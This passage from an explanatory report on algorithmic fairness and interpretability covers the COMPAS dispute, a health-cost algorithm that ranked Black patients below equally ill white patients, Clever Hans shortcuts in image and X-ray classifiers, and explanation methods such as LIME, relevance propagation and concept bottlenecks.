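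According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe was trying by 2020 to make its model public under a patent. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a reply to their work, Chouldechova agrees that transparency matters but argues that a simple public formula is not enough. Scores inform decisions but don't determine them, so reviewers also need to know how courts use the scores.

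### A visible rule that people still dispute

Rudin and colleagues tested an even simpler rule, which predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. By ProPublica's measure, a rule based only on age is unfair. Yet ProPublica's regression adjusted for age, as if differences due to age were acceptable. Rudin and colleagues argue that a public rule lets people debate this openly, and that if people can't agree on whether using age is fair, they can't agree about COMPAS either.

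Criminal history is harder to judge, because an arrest depends on the police as well as the offender. Suppose 50 out of 100 people reoffend in each of two groups, but the police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 40% and 25%. If past offences led to arrest at the same rates, someone who has committed five offences will average four arrests in the first group and 2.5 in the second, so the rule about more than three prior offences will tend to flag only the person in the first group. Testing the rule against new arrests won't expose the problem, because those arrests reflect the same policing.

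Nobody knows how large this effect is in Broward County. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people who appear not to have reoffended may have done so. If the chance of being caught differs between groups, comparisons of error rates may be misleading. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns that such datasets can contain many measurement biases and errors. In that case, the outcome being predicted is flawed as well as the inputs, a problem that also arises in health care.

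People who accept these facts still disagree about what to do. Sarah Desmarais, another published commentator, raised the issue of using arrests instead of convictions. Rudin and colleagues agreed that convictions would be a better measure but lacked complete data on them. They doubt that any useful predictors would remain without age and criminal history. If none did, decisions would return to judges, whose reasoning is also hidden and may be more biased. Chouldechova points out that some risk scores are used to direct help to high-risk people, who can then benefit from a high rating.

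Others object to punishing people more heavily for their past, even under public rules. The Sentencing Project's *Re-Punished for the Past* (2026) finds little evidence that longer sentences for people with prior convictions improve public safety, and it reports that criminal records lengthen sentences more for African Americans. Pennsylvania publishes a table that sets sentence ranges by offence and prior record. In 2023 the state's sentencing commission reduced the influence of criminal records in its guidelines.

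## The health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Medical spending is a flawed measure of illness, just as arrests are a flawed measure of crime. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial score that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The score predicted each patient's medical costs in the following year. It did not use race as an input, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, but it ranked Black patients below white patients who were equally ill.

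### Who got extra care

High-risk care management programmes give patients with complex health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive and places are limited, so health systems use software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. It referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help. The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with the insurance claims that the tool used as inputs. They also used diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings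 from medical records to check how ill each patient was.

At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients. Judging by earlier research, the gap in long-term blood sugar implied a 30% difference in death rates.

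To estimate how this affected enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the score was meant to predict. That information would not be available in advance, so 46.5% is probably higher than a better score could achieve.

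Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected. A reviewer who compared only these two figures would have missed the problem and might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

### How an accurate prediction produced the bias

The tool's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The score was fair as a prediction of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The COMPAS dispute involved two fairness measures. Here there is only one, whether people with the same score have the same average outcome, and the score passes for cost but fails for illness.

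The conclusions differ because Black patients received less care for the same level of illness. Their care cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when the researchers matched the specific conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, inflexible jobs, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system. Any model that accurately predicts spending will reproduce the effects of these barriers, whether or not race is an input.

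### A readable model with the same fault

Suppose a hospital replaces the commercial tool with a formula that anyone can read:

predicted cost = $1,000 + $2,000 × chronic illnesses + $400 × specialist visits last year

The hospital enrols everyone whose predicted cost is above $10,000. Patients A and B have the same four illnesses, equally severe. A lives near the hospital and saw specialists six times last year, while B has no car and managed only two visits. Patient C has three illnesses and saw specialists eight times.

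| Patient | Chronic illnesses | Specialist visits | Predicted cost | Extra care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | $11,400 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 2 | $9,800 | No |
| C | 3 | 8 | $10,200 | Yes |

The predictions may be exactly right, because B still has no car the following year and keeps missing appointments. Someone checking the formula's accuracy would then find no error, even though B has lost out to A, who is equally ill, and to C, who is less ill.

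The coefficients look sensible because they are correct for predicting cost: patients with more illnesses and more visits do cost more. The formula has no term whose sign any doctor could object to, as the pneumonia model did with asthma. A careful reader might object that visits measure the care people get instead of the care they need, but the reader would first have to know what the hospital wants the score for, which the formula doesn't show.

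Removing visits from the formula would give A and B the same score. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) explores this remedy with data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. It trains simple and complex models to predict cost, then tests how well they identify patients with at least three chronic diseases the following year. It concludes that when developers have only a proxy to predict, leaving out some inputs can make a score more accurate about real need and more equitable. But a developer who judges the model by how well it predicts cost will see it do worse without visits and may put them back.

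A readable rule used in hospitals may have a similar fault. Nearly every US emergency department uses the Emergency Severity Index to decide whom to see first. The index combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with an estimate of how many resources the patient will use. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit of the index at an academic medical centre. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss, and the researchers found that the index caught these conditions much more often in white patients than in Black patients. The centre had suspected that the resource estimate introduced bias, because resource use varies with race and insurance, but the playbook does not separate the estimate's effect from that of the nurses' judgements.

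### Auditing outcomes instead of reading the model

The audit of the cost score is simple to repeat. A reviewer sorts patients into bands by score, then compares the groups within each band on an independent measure of what the score should capture. Like any outcome audit, it works equally well for a short formula and a neural network.

An audit of the tool has to use the right measure, because one based on cost would have found no problem. The playbook distinguishes the ideal target, which is what the decision-maker wants to know, from the actual target, which is what the model predicts. No automatic check can reveal a mismatch between them, so a person has to state the ideal target first.

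Health measures have gaps too, because patients must see a doctor to get a diagnosis or a blood test. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. The model underestimated the risk of having diabetes for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If Black patients at the hospital were also more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, the true gap was larger than the records showed. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore compared several measures. One organisation they later worked with planned to send home-testing kits to high-risk patients who had never had their blood sugar checked.

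An audit can show that a disparity exists without showing its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain this one because they also knew what the tool was trained to predict and had the spending records. Most outside researchers lack that access, as the dispute over COMPAS showed.

### Predicting illness instead

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, without race as an input. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. Among patients not used in training, they then looked at the 3% whom each model ranked highest.

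| Target | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients but changed the other results much less. Predicting avoidable costs is a reasonable compromise for a health system that wants to save money, because these programmes mainly prevent emergencies but increase spending on primary care.

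Doctors' judgement did not make up for the faulty target. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, barely more than the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the tool's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer then changed the target to a combination of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, and they planned further work on a version for general use.

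The programmes are meant for patients who would benefit from extra care, and illness is still only a proxy for that benefit. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that better labels cannot completely solve this kind of problem, because records show only how patients fared with the care they received. The pneumonia project had the same problem, even though its target, death, was not a proxy.

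People still have to supply the candidate targets, but developers can at least compare them for bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a program for finding biased targets, and tests it on this case. It reports that the program could identify the least biased of the three targets from the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data.

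### Documenting the target

Supporters of transparency can reply that naming a model's target is a form of transparency. If a product sheet lists "patients with the greatest health needs" as the intended use and "total medical costs" as the prediction, a buyer can see the mismatch. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* recommends recording both the ideal and the actual target, along with the model's performance on each. In a hypothetical example, a manager knows only that a "risk engine" predicts risk, until a colleague reads the promotional material and learns that it predicts cost.

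The reply is correct, but it isn't a reason to prefer an interpretable model, because developers can document an opaque model's target just as easily. Disclosing the target may also achieve little if nobody scrutinizes it. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. Researchers had known since at least the 1990s that less was spent on Black patients for the same need. Both facts were public, but cost still seemed a reasonable target because sicker people cost more on average.

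US regulators have required some disclosure about predictive tools, but they are now withdrawing that requirement. Since January 2025, developers of certified medical-records software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool, including its intended use, training data, known risks and test results. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule from the federal office that runs the certification programme, is meant to reduce the burden on developers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the rule ends the disclosure requirement on 28 December 2026, along with a duty to manage the tools' risks.

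The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients. Most public comments opposed the change, and some commenters replied that the information was meant for the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. The cost score supports that objection, since a purchasing committee, unlike a doctor in the middle of a shift, has time to compare what a tool predicts with what it is meant to do.

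A separate 2024 rule prohibits discrimination through tools that support patient-care decisions. According to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, it covers risk-assessment tools as well as simple formulas and flowcharts. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) wrote that covered health-care organisations had until 1 May 2025 to review their tools for potential bias. The American College of Radiology reported that changing policy priorities and a reorganisation of the health department (HHS) had left future enforcement uncertain. A court later struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce those on race.

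Nonalgorithmic describes the nondiscrimination rule as the only remaining federal safeguard for the many tools that the Food and Drug Administration does not review as medical devices. It advises hospitals to demand the 31 pieces of information in their purchase contracts and to monitor the tools themselves.

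## Image classifiers that relied on the wrong part of the picture

A person can ask whether a model should be using a named input such as asthma, age or medical spending. An image classifier's inputs are pixels. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high contains about 150,000 numbers, none of which means much on its own. Some image models are readable by design, but most are not, so researchers usually rely on post hoc explanations to find out what a classifier uses. These explanations have exposed some striking mistakes, but in a controlled test, people did not clearly reject flawed models unless they already knew what to look for.

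Researchers often call such mistakes Clever Hans effects, after a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to unintentional changes in the handler's posture and expression, according to *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*.

### How heatmaps and LIME explain a prediction

A heatmap colours each part of a picture according to how much it contributed to the classifier's output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. A neural network calculates its output in layers of units, and each unit combines numbers from the layer before. The method starts with the output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share of the score among the units that fed into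 it:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) × R_j

Here z_ij is the amount that unit i contributed to unit j, and R_j is the share of the score that unit j has received. Suppose a picture has only two parts, a horse and a caption, and its score for "horse" is 10. Unit A supplied 8 of the points and unit B supplied 2. The caption contributed three times as much to A as the horse did, and the same amount to B. The caption therefore gets 6 + 1 = 7 points, and the horse gets 2 + 1 = 3.

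Other heatmaps show the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. These can highlight different parts of the image. When Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played the video game Breakout, relevance propagation highlighted the ball, while the gradient highlighted the area around it, because moving the ball there would have changed the network's prediction the most.

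LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs only the classifier's outputs. It divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and runs the classifier on each altered picture. It then fits a linear model g to the classifier's outputs f by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over the altered pictures z. The weight π(z) is larger for pictures that are closer to the original. LIME also limits how many patches the linear model can use, which keeps the explanation short. An invented photograph with two patches shows the idea.

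| Snow visible | Animal visible | Classifier's probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| No | No | 0.1 |

The formula 0.1 + 0.7 × snow + 0.1 × animal fits all four results, so LIME would highlight the snow.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on interpretable text classifiers, so that they could check its explanations, and it recovered more than 90% of the words that the classifiers used. They also note that highlighting patches of a picture cannot explain why a classifier labels every sepia photograph "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture. They add that LIME's linear model may describe a classifier badly if the classifier is far from linear even for pictures very similar to the original.

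### The horse classifier and the source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network already trained on a larger collection. The other used an older method, Fisher vectors, which summarises small regions of a picture as a long list of statistics and gives each statistic a weight. They found horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older method.

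The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but for some pictures the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted a source tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, because they came from the same horse-themed website. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse".

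The test and training photographs came from the same collection, so the tag improved the test score too. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the problem. The last step of the Fisher vector classifier is a linear model, but its inputs were statistics about small image regions, and no single weight corresponded to the tag. The linear model might have been readable if its inputs had been meaningful.

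The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them. Given a shipwreck on land, it answered "aeroplane".

Lapuschkin and colleagues first found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which takes too long for a large dataset. They then developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups. The program shrinks each heatmap to a 20 × 20 grid and links it to the heatmaps most similar to it. From these links it calculates the matrix

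L = D − W

where W records which heatmaps are linked and D records how many links each one has. The number of groups with no links between them equals the number of zeros among the matrix's eigenvalues, a set of numbers that summarise its structure. Four heatmaps linked in two separate pairs, for example, give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups are rarely so separate. A weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs raises the second eigenvalue to about 0.1, but the large gap before the next value still indicates two groups.

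For the horse pictures, the program found four groups of heatmaps. One highlighted horses and riders, another hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, and two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. Clustering the pictures themselves did not separate the tagged ones, because the tag covers only a few pixels.

The program also found that the neural network had learned to use the borders of aeroplane pictures. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers' software filled the empty borders by repeating the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had not noticed the problem when they earlier inspected heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object by hand.

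This is good evidence that explanations can reveal a flaw nobody suspected, at least when the cue recurs in many pictures and appears similarly in their heatmaps. People still have to judge whether each group of similar heatmaps shows a flaw. Some users might accept a hurdle as reasonable evidence that a horse is present, even though it is not part of the horse.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

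Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine learning course, saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right about eight, but it had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered both questions again after seeing LIME's explanations.

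| Students' answers | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the test was easy. Almost half the students had already thought of the background, and the two mistakes were strong clues. No comparison group saw the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second viewing.

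A second experiment used a flaw that occurred naturally in the training data. A classifier trained to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On religious web pages from other sources, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

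Crowd workers with no training in machine learning looked at LIME's explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use. Retraining the classifier without those words improved its accuracy on the web pages. So explanations of an opaque model can help people fix its faults as well as find them, when the explanations consist of words that people can judge.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

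Hospitals leave traces in their X-rays, and a classifier can use these instead of signs of disease. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes neural networks trained and tested on 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labeled with pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The table gives each network's AUC.

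| Training data | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of new patients from the two, but did much worse within each one. The mixture makes the task easier because it includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, scores 0.861. In about 73% of the pairs that AUC compares, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without comes from NIH, so this ranking is correct. In about another 25%, both patients come from the same source, so they tie, which counts as half correct. This gives 0.73 + 0.25/2, or about 0.86.

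In Indiana, the same network's AUC dropped to 0.815. This is still higher than the AUC of either network trained on a single source, so combining the data may have helped, but a hospital that expected 0.931 would have been badly misled. The Indiana figure is also uncertain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to test whether an X-ray could be traced to its hospital system. The network was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the picture also identified the source. The researchers divided each picture into 49 regions, and in a sample of 100 NIH X-rays an average of about 36 regions were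 each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% confidence. The differences between the hospital systems' pictures may come from image processing or compression, but a heatmap can only show where they are, not what caused them.

Using data from a single hospital does not necessarily remove misleading cues. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images had inverted colours and distinctive text, including a note that the scanner was portable. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images. Rudin was discussing this study when she claimed that an interpretable model would have exposed the word "portable", but the word was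 only one of many cues.

Showing that a network can recognise a hospital does not prove that the pneumonia network uses this ability, so Zech and colleagues tested whether it does. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, each drawn half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every group but varied the rate at each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
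|---|---|---|
| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9%, 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1%, 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1%, 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference between the rates grew, the network did better on patients from the training hospitals and worse on patients in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than any heatmap in the study, and it required no access to the network's internal calculations.

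### Planted cues that users did not know about

In practice, someone checking a model does not know whether it has a hidden flaw or what the flaw might be. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recreated this situation by planting three cues in training images: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. In each flawed training set, the cue appeared only in pictures of one class, such as hands of children who had not reached puberty.

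The researchers then checked that the models relied on the cue by adding it to pictures that a model had placed in other classes and measuring how often the answer switched to the cue's class. They counted a model as flawed if the answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They compared four kinds of heatmap with two other methods. One, called TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses in advance. The other ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction.

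The researchers gave pictures containing the tag to both kinds of model and compared the resulting heatmaps with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match.

| Heatmap method | Bone age, flawed model | Bone age, sound model | Dog breeds, flawed model | Dog breeds, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
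| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag in both flawed and sound models. For dog breeds, the gradient heatmaps of the sound model matched the ideal map slightly better than those of the flawed model. A reviewer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the model relies on it. A reviewer who looks only at pictures without the tag will never see it highlighted. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

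TCAV detected the tag and the stripes without false alarms, but only when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it missed the blur. Ranking the training pictures worked for all three cues if the user started with a picture that contained the cue, which again requires the user to suspect that cue already.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. These are the median ratings for flawed models.

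| Explanation shown | Uninformed participants | Informed participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made uninformed participants a little more cautious, but no method led them to reject the flawed models. Only informed participants who used TCAV rejected them. A warning alone was not enough, since informed participants who saw no explanation still gave a rating of 4.

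These results are compatible with the husky experiment, in which the students could easily see the snow in the pictures and many had already suspected it. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or group many heatmaps together, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did to find the aeroplane borders. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown cues after all. Explanations can also make a biased model look harmless, sometimes by design.

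### Models trained without labels

Many developers now build an image classifier by training a small classifier on top of a foundation model. This model has already learned a general representation from a large collection of pictures without labels for any particular task. A flaw in the foundation model can then affect every classifier that uses it.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such flaws. A journal version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, appeared in 2025. They used an existing extension of relevance propagation that explains similarities instead of single predictions. Two pictures count as similar if the dot product of their vectors is large, and the extended method divides this product among pairs of patches, one from each picture. This shows which parts of the two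 pictures make the model treat them as alike, before anyone has chosen a task.

The first example was PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. The researchers used its representation to build a detector for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive pictures all came from one collection on GitHub, while most of the negative ones came from NIH. The detector's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative test pictures from GitHub (10 of only 25). According to the explanations, PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both had written annotations, which may have caused these errors.

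Three general-purpose models had related problems. CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions, treated photographs of garbage trucks as similar because they shared a logo. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching different crops of the same picture, responded to the people in photographs of people with fish and ignored the fish. To test what happens when these cues stop being useful, Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo to every truck picture and kept only the fish pictures that included people.

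| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The cues these models relied on depended on the training method as well as the data. CLIP's training rewards reading text because it helps the model match pictures with captions. Cropping favours whatever appears in the middle of a picture, and a person in two crops is often enough to show that they belong together. Once the researchers knew the cause of CLIP's errors, the repair was fairly simple. They removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text, which raised accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0% without reducing it on the original pictures.

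Another of their examples shows that a mistake can go unnoticed even in a very simple model. Factories use anomaly detectors to find damaged products. One such detector uses a one-line formula that scores a picture by how far its pixels are from those in its nearest neighbours among pictures of undamaged products. Explanations showed that the detector depended partly on fine, irrelevant detail in the background. Reading the formula was not enough to reveal this, because its effect depended on the pictures. When the researchers resized the pictures with a better method that smooths out such detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring all the pictures first largely fixed the problem.

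Researchers still find such problems in models that combine vision and language. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how models that associate objects with particular backgrounds can report objects that are not in the picture. It also notes that tests often give an overall error rate without separating answers based on the object from those based on the background.

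*SPELUNKA* (2026) presents a way to search for associations that nobody has listed in advance. One model captions each picture, and another extracts the objects, descriptions and settings from the caption. The program merges terms with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television", and records which pictures contain each one. It then looks for spurious correlations between these terms and a vision-language model's responses to a query. This method would suit cues such as snow or a person holding a fish, which captions usually mention. It is less likely to catch blue borders around an aeroplane or the processing that distinguishes one hospital's X-rays from another's.

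## Image models that must reason through named concepts

A heatmap shows where a cue is but not what it is, so some researchers build image models that predict from concepts people can name, such as a bone spur in a knee X-ray or the colour of a bird's wing. The explanation is part of the model's calculation, as Rudin recommends. In practice, the number a model computes for a named concept can also encode other information, and experiments on medical images suggest that some patterns have no name a reader would recognise.

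### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design with two parts. A neural network g turns the picture x into scores for a fixed list of concepts, and a second, smaller model f calculates the answer from those scores alone:

answer = f(g(x))

The training pictures need labels for every concept as well as for the answer. Suppose such a model grades arthritis of the knee from 0 to 3, using two concepts with scores between 0 and 1:

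grade = 0.3 + 1.2 × bone spur + 1.5 × narrowed joint

For one X-ray the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, so the grade is 0.3 + 1.08 + 0.3 = 1.68, or about 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is only a flaw in the image and changes the 0.9 to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.6, or about 1. Editing a term in the additive pneumonia model changed every later prediction, but this correction fixes only one X-ray. The network will probably make the same mistake the next time that flaw appears.

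Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores that g produces. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

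so a small λ favours accurate answers over accurate concepts.

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as an ordinary network. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so the result does not show how well a radiologist would do with the model in a clinic.

### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

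Koh and colleagues tested whether concepts protect against shortcuts by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species appeared against its own kind of background. For the test, they reassigned the backgrounds, so a species always shown against the sky in training might now appear on a grassy plain.

| Model | Wrong species, original photographs | Wrong species, changed backgrounds |
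|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck models did better because the background in the training images was a poor clue to each concept, although it was a perfect clue to the species. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so each concept appeared on many backgrounds.

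The bottleneck models still got almost half the birds wrong. They also misjudged about eight of the 112 concepts per picture, compared with about four in the original photographs, so the backgrounds probably affected the concept scores too. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and say the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and testing. Webbed feet, for example, would help little if every species that had them appeared over water in training.

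### When a score carries more than its name

Leakage occurs when a concept score contains information about something other than the concept it is named after. In the knee example, suppose a score above 0.5 means a spur is present. The network could give spurs a score of 0.6 in X-rays from one hospital and 0.9 in those from another with sicker patients. It would still identify every spur correctly, but the same knee would get a grade 0.36 higher at the second hospital. The hospital cue that affected the pneumonia classifiers could therefore still affect the grade through the "bone spur" score.

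Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training knee models with only one concept each. Predicting the grade from that concept's true value gave a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. Their concept scores could only predict the grade better than the true values did if they contained information beyond the concept itself. Independent training largely avoided this leakage, with errors between 0.58 and 0.79.

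Margeloiu and colleagues also made heatmaps of the bird concepts. The heatmaps for leg colour did not highlight the legs, even with independent training. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that heatmaps may not suit these models, but the labels could also be responsible, because Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes. A network could therefore get the leg colour right by recognising the species from its head.

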